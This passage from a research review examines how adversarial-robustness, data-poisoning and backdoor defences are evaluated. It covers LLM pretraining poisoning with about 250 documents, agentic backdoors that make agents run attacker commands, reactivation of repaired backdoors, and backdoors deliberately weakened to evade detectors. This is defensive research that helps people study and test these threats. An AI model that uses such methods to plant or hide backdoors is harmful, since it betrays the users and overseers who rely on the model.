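In all three cases, the network with the add-on was less robust than the original. The successful attack on MeanSparse used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the 2018 technique that replaces an awkward step with a smoother one when computing gradients. The attack on SODEF needed only adversarial examples built on the original network. MeanSparse still comes first when models are ranked by the AutoAttack column alone, as Bunzel ranked them.

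### Dummy classes

A defence can also defeat AutoAttack by changing what counts as an error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that give every real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class model has 20 outputs. During training, the model learns to label ordinary cat images "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". In use, either output counts as "cat".

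AutoAttack tries to make some other output score higher than "cat". The easiest one to raise is usually "dummy cat", because the model has learned to send attacked images there. The attack then stops making useful progress, since the final answer is still correct. To succeed, it has to satisfy

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

where K is the number of real classes and y + K is the dummy partner of class y. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes down both outputs and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher.

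| Dummy-class defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| With standard adversarial training | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| With MART, a variant of it | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| With consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% |

The new attack took 1,000 steps, compared with about 4,900 for AutoAttack, so the difference was not due to a longer search. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in 2020, when an attack raised the scores of detectors that did not affect the final decision. Dummy classes need no randomness, zero gradients or optimisation loop, so RobustBench's three exclusions would not apply to them. The defence is considerably less robust than other ResNet-18 networks, which reach over 50% robust accuracy on the leaderboard without extra data.

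### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them together to one network. Separate classifiers make predictions from different layers of that network, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions while limiting the influence of any single layer. Attacks on the model changed images in ways that people could interpret, such as adding cat-like features when the target was "cat". Many robust models have this property, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw it as a side effect of robustness.

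Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then checked whether the original attack code could find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one for only 60% of the images.

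Their own attack started with ordinary PGD and added known techniques one at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

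Combining this with a second attack gave 10.9% and 13.6%. These tests used only 100 images per data set, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The defence's randomness would have kept it off RobustBench, so part of the problem was that researchers used AutoAttack in a setting where its designers had warned that standard tests were unreliable.

The first version of the re-test was also wrong. It reported almost no remaining robustness, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack broke the perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to each round's change from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected results above. They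 now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

In a preliminary test, Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model, which is still less than half the accuracy estimated with AutoAttack for the public version. He argued that some successful attacks also change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of classes, most people chose "road", as the model had. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding about invalid images, but two pictures shown to one audience are weak evidence of how often it happens.

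Implementations of the same standard attack can also differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* compared several versions of Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, scoring each by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks tested. One software library's version scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%.

Despite these failures, AutoAttack remains the usual test for new adversarial-training methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) runs it on the full test set and adds a separate attack that relaxes the perturbation limit during the search.

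### Certified accuracy

Scores under attack are upper bounds, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that the model answers correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{RA}_{true}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{RA}_{measured}(\varepsilon)$$

One way to get such a proof is to calculate the range of values possible at each layer of the network. Each pixel can change by at most ε, which limits how far each value in the next layer can change, and so on to the logits. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest possible logit, no attack within the limit can succeed.

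One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, so no future attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points. But its accuracy on unattacked images is only 44.73%. The record holder's score of 73.71% has no such guarantee, but an attack would have to lower it by more than 41 points to put that model below the certified one.

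How much accuracy a model gives up for a robustness proof depends on the data set. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tested a certified model with 98.38% clean accuracy. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, it had 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was the most robust of the nine MNIST models they tested, including those without a proof.

Randomised smoothing offers a different guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, often around 1,000, and combines the results. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a statistical bound gives a distance from the image within which the prediction will stay the same, with a small chance that this guarantee is wrong. Each image takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a single classification.

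## Data poisoning and backdoor attacks under a common test

Researchers had overestimated data-poisoning attacks, whereas in the earlier cases designers had overestimated their defences. A data-poisoning attacker alters some of the examples a model learns from so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker wants. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced high success rates for four well-known attacks on image classifiers, but most of those rates collapsed when the team made ordinary changes to how the models were trained.

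### Four attacks, with and without a trigger

In triggerless poisoning, the attacker chooses one target image in advance and poisons the training data so that the model gives this image a particular wrong label. Unlike in a backdoor attack, the attacker doesn't modify the input at test time.

All four attacks are meant to be "clean-label", which means that the poisoned images keep their correct labels and differ only slightly from the originals, so a person checking the data should notice nothing. In *BadNets*, by contrast, Gu and colleagues had changed the labels on their poisoned images.

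Two of the attacks are triggerless, and both use the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before choosing a class. In Feature Collision, the attacker alters pictures of frogs, for example, until their features nearly match those of one particular aeroplane image, the target. A model that learns to label these pictures "frog" will tend to label the aeroplane "frog" too. In Convex Polytope, the target's features only need to be a weighted average of the poisoned images' features, so no single poisoned image has to match the target.

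The other two attacks use a small patch as a trigger. In the Clean Label Backdoor, the attacker adds adversarial noise and then the patch to correctly labelled images. The noise makes the object harder to recognise, which makes the model more likely to rely on the patch. In the Hidden Trigger Backdoor, the poisoned training images look ordinary and don't contain the patch, but their features match those of images that do.

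### One hundred trials for each setting

For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly chose a target image, the images to poison and one of ten trained copies of a network. They then trained a model on the poisoned data and checked whether it gave the target the attacker's label. The success rate is the share of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded. Each trial requires training a new model, so this rate measures how often poisoning works, whereas the usual backdoor rate measures the share of triggered images that fool one trained model.

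They first recreated one of the original set-ups for each attack, using CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Victim model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 50 of 50,000 | AlexNet variant, all layers trained further | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 of 500 | ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 88% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 500 of 50,000 | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% |
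| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 800 of 50,000 | AlexNet variant, last layer retrained | 69% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, since almost everything else in the table differs too.

The original papers used far fewer trials. The Feature Collision paper used 30 per experiment, the Convex Polytope paper used 50, and the Hidden Trigger paper reported ten on CIFAR-10. At a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten trials and under 5 with 100. The two triggerless papers also concentrated on particular pairs of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured success rates of 80% and 83% on those pairs, slightly lower than on random pairs, so this choice had not made the attacks look stronger.

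### What ordinary changes did

The team then changed one part of each set-up at a time:

| Change | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
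| Victim first trained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (already so) | 2% |

Data augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which most people who train image classifiers do anyway. (The 19% comes from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives 12%.) This test also rescaled the pixel values and used SGD, the usual training algorithm for such networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, the algorithm used in the two triggerless papers. Their figures support this only for Convex Polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with augmentation and Adam. Feature Collision succeeded slightly less often with Adam, at 42%, so most of the drop in its success rate came from the augmentation and rescaling.

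The triggerless attacks also depended on the exact target image. When the team flipped it left to right, Feature Collision's success rate fell to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car can't control the angle from which the camera sees it.

Some of the "clean" images were also visibly altered. Feature Collision had no limit on how much an image could change, only a penalty that discouraged large changes but allowed them if they brought the image's features close enough to the target's. One poisoned "cat" was unrecognisable. Convex Polytope had a limit of 25.5/255, but this allowed every pixel to change by a tenth of the full range, and one of its aeroplanes came out extremely noisy. Its designers had compared it with Feature Collision despite the different rules on how much an image could change.

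### The common benchmark

To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same data, 8/255 limit and number of poisoned images for each one. They also added two newer triggerless attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. In the first two columns below, the victim retrains the last layer of an existing network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the third, the victim trains a new network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

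| Attack | Network known | Network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The four original attacks look weak on the common test, but this weakness doesn't extend to poisoning in general. Bullseye Polytope succeeds most of the time when the attacker knows the network, and Witches' Brew succeeds in a quarter of trials in the hardest setting.

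The low rates show that the original attacks work poorly under these conditions, but an attacker who prepared for them might do better. For example, with 250 poisoned images out of 2,500 and an unknown network, Feature Collision's success rate rose from 17% to 69% when the attacker prepared the images on several networks instead of one. Measured attack success is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

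### Why a percentage is not enough

Poisoning papers usually state the attacker's budget as the percentage of the training data the attacker can alter, or k/n for k poisoned examples in a training set of size n. This is a fair basis for comparison only if success depends only on this ratio, so that 5 poisoned images in 500 work as well as 500 in 50,000.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by keeping the share at 1% while the training set grew. Each attack otherwise kept its own original set-up:

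| Poisoned images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex Polytope beats Feature Collision by 54 points on the smallest training set and loses by 52 on the largest. A researcher who reports only "1% poisoned" could get either ranking by choosing the size of the training set. Convex Polytope became less successful as the count k rose from 5 to 500, so these results don't show that k is the right measure instead.

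The poisoning percentages in the literature may also be unrealistic. When the team searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. In a data set with 1,000 classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole.

### 250 documents

This question matters more for language models, whose training sets are enormous. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million poisoned tokens. Anthropic called this assumption unrealistic, because larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage soon implies more poisoned text than anyone is likely to plant.

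Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that ratio. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

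They did not define success as a share of attacks. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing evenly among 50 tokens each time. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the backdoor as successful if the average perplexity of the model's output rose by more than 50.

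With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every model size, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The table shows the result as a count and a percentage, and the last column shows how many documents the attacker would need if the smallest model's percentage applied to every model.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
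|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

As a percentage, the largest model seems about 22 times easier to poison than the smallest. As a count, they are equally easy.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test was coarse. The number of documents needed is between 100 and 250 for each model, so it could still vary by a factor of up to 2.5 across models. It clearly does not grow by the factor of 22 that a fixed percentage would require.

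Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, this time measuring the share of triggered responses that switched. Passing 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest data set but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted this formula to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the data set:

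$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n) = \Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The formula implies that reaching an 80% success rate on a data set 100 times larger takes only about 17% more poisoned examples. The team warned that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

Other training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The 250-document figure is therefore specific to one simple behaviour and one way of training. It also describes models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The German backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero when Souly and colleagues simulated such training on a different model.

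### Extensions and challenges in 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but argues that it does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They again stated the budget as a percentage, and they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 responses contained the command. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts in one run of a 4-billion-parameter model, after all its later training. With 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%. Because one response in 32 was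 enough, the rate per response could be as low as 0.04%. An intermediate share of 0.01% gave only 0.8%, which they attributed to noise, since they ran each of the lower settings once. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents always rose together, and the experiment can't show which one matters.

The results of Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, are harder to explain by the count alone. They poisoned a fixed share of tokens to make models favour one company over a competitor. Their largest model saw about 20 times as much poisoned text as their smallest, yet before further training the effect was roughly the same at every size. If the count alone determined the effect, the larger models should have shown a stronger one, unless the effect was already near its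 maximum. After further training, the larger models retained less of the effect.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a partial theoretical explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, which analyses a single artificial neuron that can be solved exactly. If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 100, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times stronger, but one that learns its features needs a trigger only about three times stronger. They describe this as consistent with the near-constant count. But their analysis assumes unlimited data, so it measures poisoning only as a share of the data and can't predict a count.

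For some questions, a percentage may still be the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning without a trigger harms a model's general performance on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data, though the exponent changed with model size and training time.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) challenge both measures most directly in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples, all containing the name "Michael", which were meant to make it answer in German. When trained on these examples alone, the model never did. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The backdoor became effective even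 though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and their share of the training data fell from 100% to under 5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples, which show the same task without the name, provide a contrast. If every training example contains the name, nothing in the data links German to the name rather than to the task. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not help, and 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of responses.

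This does not contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, whose models always had plenty of clean data. But it means that testing poisoned examples on their own can make a dangerous set look harmless, and that researchers need to report both the number of poisoned examples and the amount and kind of clean data mixed with them.

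## Backdoor removal and what a low success rate leaves behind

A company that downloads a trained model may suspect a backdoor but lack the data or money to train a replacement. Researchers have therefore developed repair methods, which change the finished model, usually using a small set of trusted images. Some prune neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. Others train the model further on the trusted images, or reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to ignore it.

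### Two numbers for each repair

Researchers usually score a repair by measuring attack success and clean accuracy afterwards, the same two numbers they use to score a backdoor attack. A good repair brings attack success close to zero and barely changes clean accuracy.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that further training on clean data cut one attack's success rate to 0.20% on Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. But the same training ruined the model's ability to answer ordinary questions, lowering its score on them from 83.56 to 8.66.

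The success rate and clean accuracy are incomplete measures, even together. The success rate is measured with one trigger, applied unchanged to the model as it stands. It also falls when the model gives a triggered stop sign some other wrong label, since only the target label counts. Clean accuracy is an average over all classes, so a large loss in one class may hardly affect it.

### Retraining on a few triggered images

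In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low success rate means that the backdoor is gone. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and repaired the models with five published methods. They then retrained each repaired model for five passes through a small data set. For CIFAR-10, this set held 1,000 images, and between one and ten of them carried the trigger, depending on the attack. In the main set-up, the original attacker had poisoned 2,500 images.

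The table gives average attack success over the four backdoors in that set-up, a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned. The average was 99.1% before any repair.

| Repair method | How it works | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Prunes neurons that are sensitive to adversarial changes | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | Searches for trigger-like changes and trains the model to resist them | 2.9% | 98.3% |
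| FT-SAM | Trains further on clean images, with an optimiser that favours stable solutions | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | Trains further while pushing the final layer away from its old weights | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and trains against it | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | Trains on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| None (model never had a backdoor) | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |

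Across Min and colleagues' experiments, models repaired with ANP and FST, which they considered the leading methods, regained about 82% and 85% attack success on average. Clean accuracy did not reveal this weakness. In the set-up above, it was 94.6% before repair and between 92.6% and 94.0% after repair with the five published methods.

The claim that all these methods quickly lose their protection is true on average but not in every case. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, one backdoor that ANP had removed stayed at a 0.8% success rate after retraining. A ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU regained only 18% on the BadNets attack.

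### Why the two controls matter

Min and colleagues applied the same retraining to a model that never had a backdoor, and the attack's success rate rose to only 2.7%. This makes it unlikely that the high rates in the other models came from a new backdoor planted by the retraining.

This control works only if the number of triggered images is small enough. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and noted that ten would have significantly raised the success rate on a clean model too. Anyone who repeats the test with another data set or trigger therefore has to find a suitable number again and report the clean model's result beside the others.

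Exact purification's 2.2% result shows that a repaired model can pass the test. A model that once had a backdoor therefore doesn't always relearn it quickly after repair, and an impossible test can't explain why the five published methods failed. Defenders can't normally use exact purification, though, because it requires the real trigger.

The exactly purified model may be a slightly stricter standard than removal, because training a model to give triggered images their correct labels may teach it to ignore the trigger, not just forget it. On one of the four backdoors, retraining brought the attack success rate to 4.9% in the exactly purified model and 8.1% in the model that never had a backdoor.

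### Moving further from the backdoored model

To find out what exact purification did differently, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. With exact purification, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model supplied more than 80% of the mixture, but with the other methods it had typically risen by over 20 points once that share passed about half. Min and colleagues concluded that ordinary repairs stop too early, at weights that have a low attack success rate but are still close enough to the backdoored model for a little retraining to undo the repair.

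Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing. At each training step, it moves a distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored model, and computes the gradient there:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{W})$$

Here η is the learning rate and L is the loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. The backdoor is stronger at W̃ than at W, so the gradient can still be used to weaken it after the success rate at W has fallen.

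In the main set-up, PAM left an attack success rate of 2.2% after repair and 4.5% after retraining. The rate after retraining was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class data set. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three data sets, but its results contradict this. PAM also lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny-ImageNet.

For one backdoor, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut attack success after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a real defender does not know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%.

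*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) re-tested PAM and confirmed that the other repair methods it compared did not hold up. PAM held up against some attacks but was unreliable against Refool, SIG and Narcissus, which Min and colleagues had not tested. The paper proposes another repair method, BI-BAU, which left an average attack success rate of 12.48% in one reactivation test, compared with 10.04% for an idealised repair. BI-BAU's designers reported that result themselves, as PAM's designers did for PAM in 2024.

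### Attackers who cannot retrain the model

Someone who attacks a deployed traffic-sign classifier can show it a sign but usually can't change its weights. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their retraining attack is impractical in this situation. The attack may still be a fair test of a repair, depending on what the repair's designers claim.

If the claim is that the backdoor is gone, the retraining test is fair, because the comparison with a clean model shows that some of the backdoor remains, no matter who does the retraining. If the claim is only that the attacker's trigger no longer works on this model as deployed, the low success rate directly supports it and the retraining test does not refute it.

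The second claim can also stop applying when a company adopts the model, because companies often fine-tune a model on their own data before using it. An attacker who slips a few triggered images into those data carries out the retraining without access to the weights. Min and colleagues mention such fine-tuning as a reason to care about the result, but they did not simulate a company that fine-tunes for its own purposes and unknowingly includes the triggered images.

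They also built the Query-based Reactivation Attack, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a small network to add a perturbation of up to 16/255 to each triggered image, meant to make the repaired model respond as its retrained version would. This raised attack success by 66 points on average.

A perturbation that large can fool many ordinary classifiers. The first version of the attack also worked on clean models, so it was at least partly producing ordinary adversarial examples. Min and colleagues added a term that penalises success on an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. The perturbations then had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger.

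Describing this as an attack by "merely querying" the model understates the access it requires. To train the perturbation network, the attacker needs the outputs of a retrained copy of the repaired model, which someone who can only send queries doesn't have. The team's transfer test is a fairer guide to the practical threat. It used perturbations prepared for one repair method against models repaired by other methods, and attack success averaged 32.1%. This is far below the rates after retraining but far above the few per cent that standard scoring gives.

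*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) comes closer to what an outside attacker could do. Its attack searches for one change to the trigger that revives the backdoor on many images, without retraining the model. One version uses the model's internals. Another only queries the model, using an extension of AutoAttack's Square Attack. In a third, the attacker imitates the defence on their own copies of the model and transfers the modified trigger to the target. These are more suitable tests than retraining for a repair meant to protect a deployed model, provided the tester runs the same search on a clean model.

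### Backdoors built to have a low success rate

An attacker can lower the success rate too. Riaz and Yu planted an ordinary backdoor, then trained the model on triggered images with their correct labels until the success rate fell below a chosen limit. This is essentially exact purification stopped early, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same. A low success rate can therefore result from a repair or from an attacker's attempt to hide the backdoor.

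Riaz and Yu tested detectors rather than repair methods. Four detectors that recognised the original backdoors classified the weakened versions as clean. One of them, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well it works on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it scored an ordinary backdoor 0.91, the weakened one 0.16 and a clean model 0.11.

The researchers tested whether the weakened backdoor was still useful by taking triggered images on which it had failed and altering them step by step, following the gradient towards the target class. These images reached the target class in about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model. They concluded that the trigger still pulled the model towards the target.

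That is probably right, but the comparison changes both the model and the image. Running triggered images through the clean model would have separated the two effects. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also use the 30 steps to make an adversarial example instead. The better argument for the backdoor is that it survives image cleaning. Reducing the image's colour depth and blurring it undid 80% of the gradient attacks but almost none of the backdoor attacks.

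### Damage to single classes

The second number, clean accuracy, has its own blind spot. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. If R<sub>c</sub> is the change for class c, and w<sub>c</sub> that class's share of the test images, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c R_c$$

With 100 equally large classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only half a point, and gains in other classes can cancel that.

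Song and colleagues chose which version of each repaired model to examine as a conventional evaluator would. Among the versions with attack success of at most 10%, they took the one with the highest clean accuracy, and only then looked at individual classes. Some of the results, averaged over repeated repairs, were:

| Data set and attack | Repair | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
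|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 points | 52.00 points |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 points | 25.00 points |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 points | 29.44 points |
| Traffic signs, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 points | 25.19 points |

A car maker would be unlikely to accept a repair that makes the model miss an extra quarter of the examples of one traffic sign, even though all four repairs look successful by the usual score.

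A defender can't find the damage by checking only the attacker's target class. In 36 of the 48 combinations of data set, attack and repair, that class was never the worst hit, although it was hit hardest in the first row. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes.

Small losses in the worst class need some caution because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 results will look bad partly by chance. Chance could explain much of a nine-point loss, the smallest in Song and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 results, but not much of a 52-point loss. They also report the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of classes, which is less sensitive to a single unlucky class. That average was 12.43 points in the first row.

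### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined how researchers test backdoor defences of all kinds, including those that clean the training data or change how the model is trained. They read 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading AI and security conferences.

- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, far below the share for new adversarial-example defences in 2020.
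- Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the version with 1,000 classes.
- Nine reported how stealthy the attacks were.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Clean accuracy appeared in about 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences. The figures for attack success were about 65% and 80%.

Some papers propose detectors, which are more naturally measured by detection and false-alarm rates. But a reader can't judge a repair without knowing how it affects clean accuracy.

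The choice of attacks was also narrow. The newest of the five most common ones dates from 2021, and most papers used dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model defence can look good or useless depending on whether it is tested on dirty-label or clean-label attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two defences, BEEAR and CRoW, reduced dirty-label attacks to average success rates of 17.3% and 15.6%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. With a third defence, RepGuard, the average success rate was 30.6% for clean-label attacks and 91.7% for dirty-label ones.

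### Testing the defences on larger data sets

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 16 defences with five attacks and four network designs. Their abstract also gives the number of defences as 16, but the main text gives it as 15. Their list has 15 rows, one of which contains two methods, I-BAU and BAN.

Several defences worked well on MNIST. The table shows average results for some of them on two harder data sets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Clean accuracy without an attack or a defence ranged from 72% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and from 58% to 82% on ImageNet-1K, depending on the network.

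| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
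| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

On ImageNet-1K, most defences left the backdoor active, ruined the model or did both. Abad and colleagues concluded that only Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the training data, scaled to this data set. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift left the backdoor working nearly half the time and cut clean accuracy to 12.2%, so it isn't reliable either.

Some of the success rates have little to do with backdoors. NAD's 50.0% on ImageNet-1K comes with clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. NAD had the same 50.0% "attack success" on unpoisoned data. The ruined models probably gave every image the same label, and in half of the runs that label was the attacker's target.

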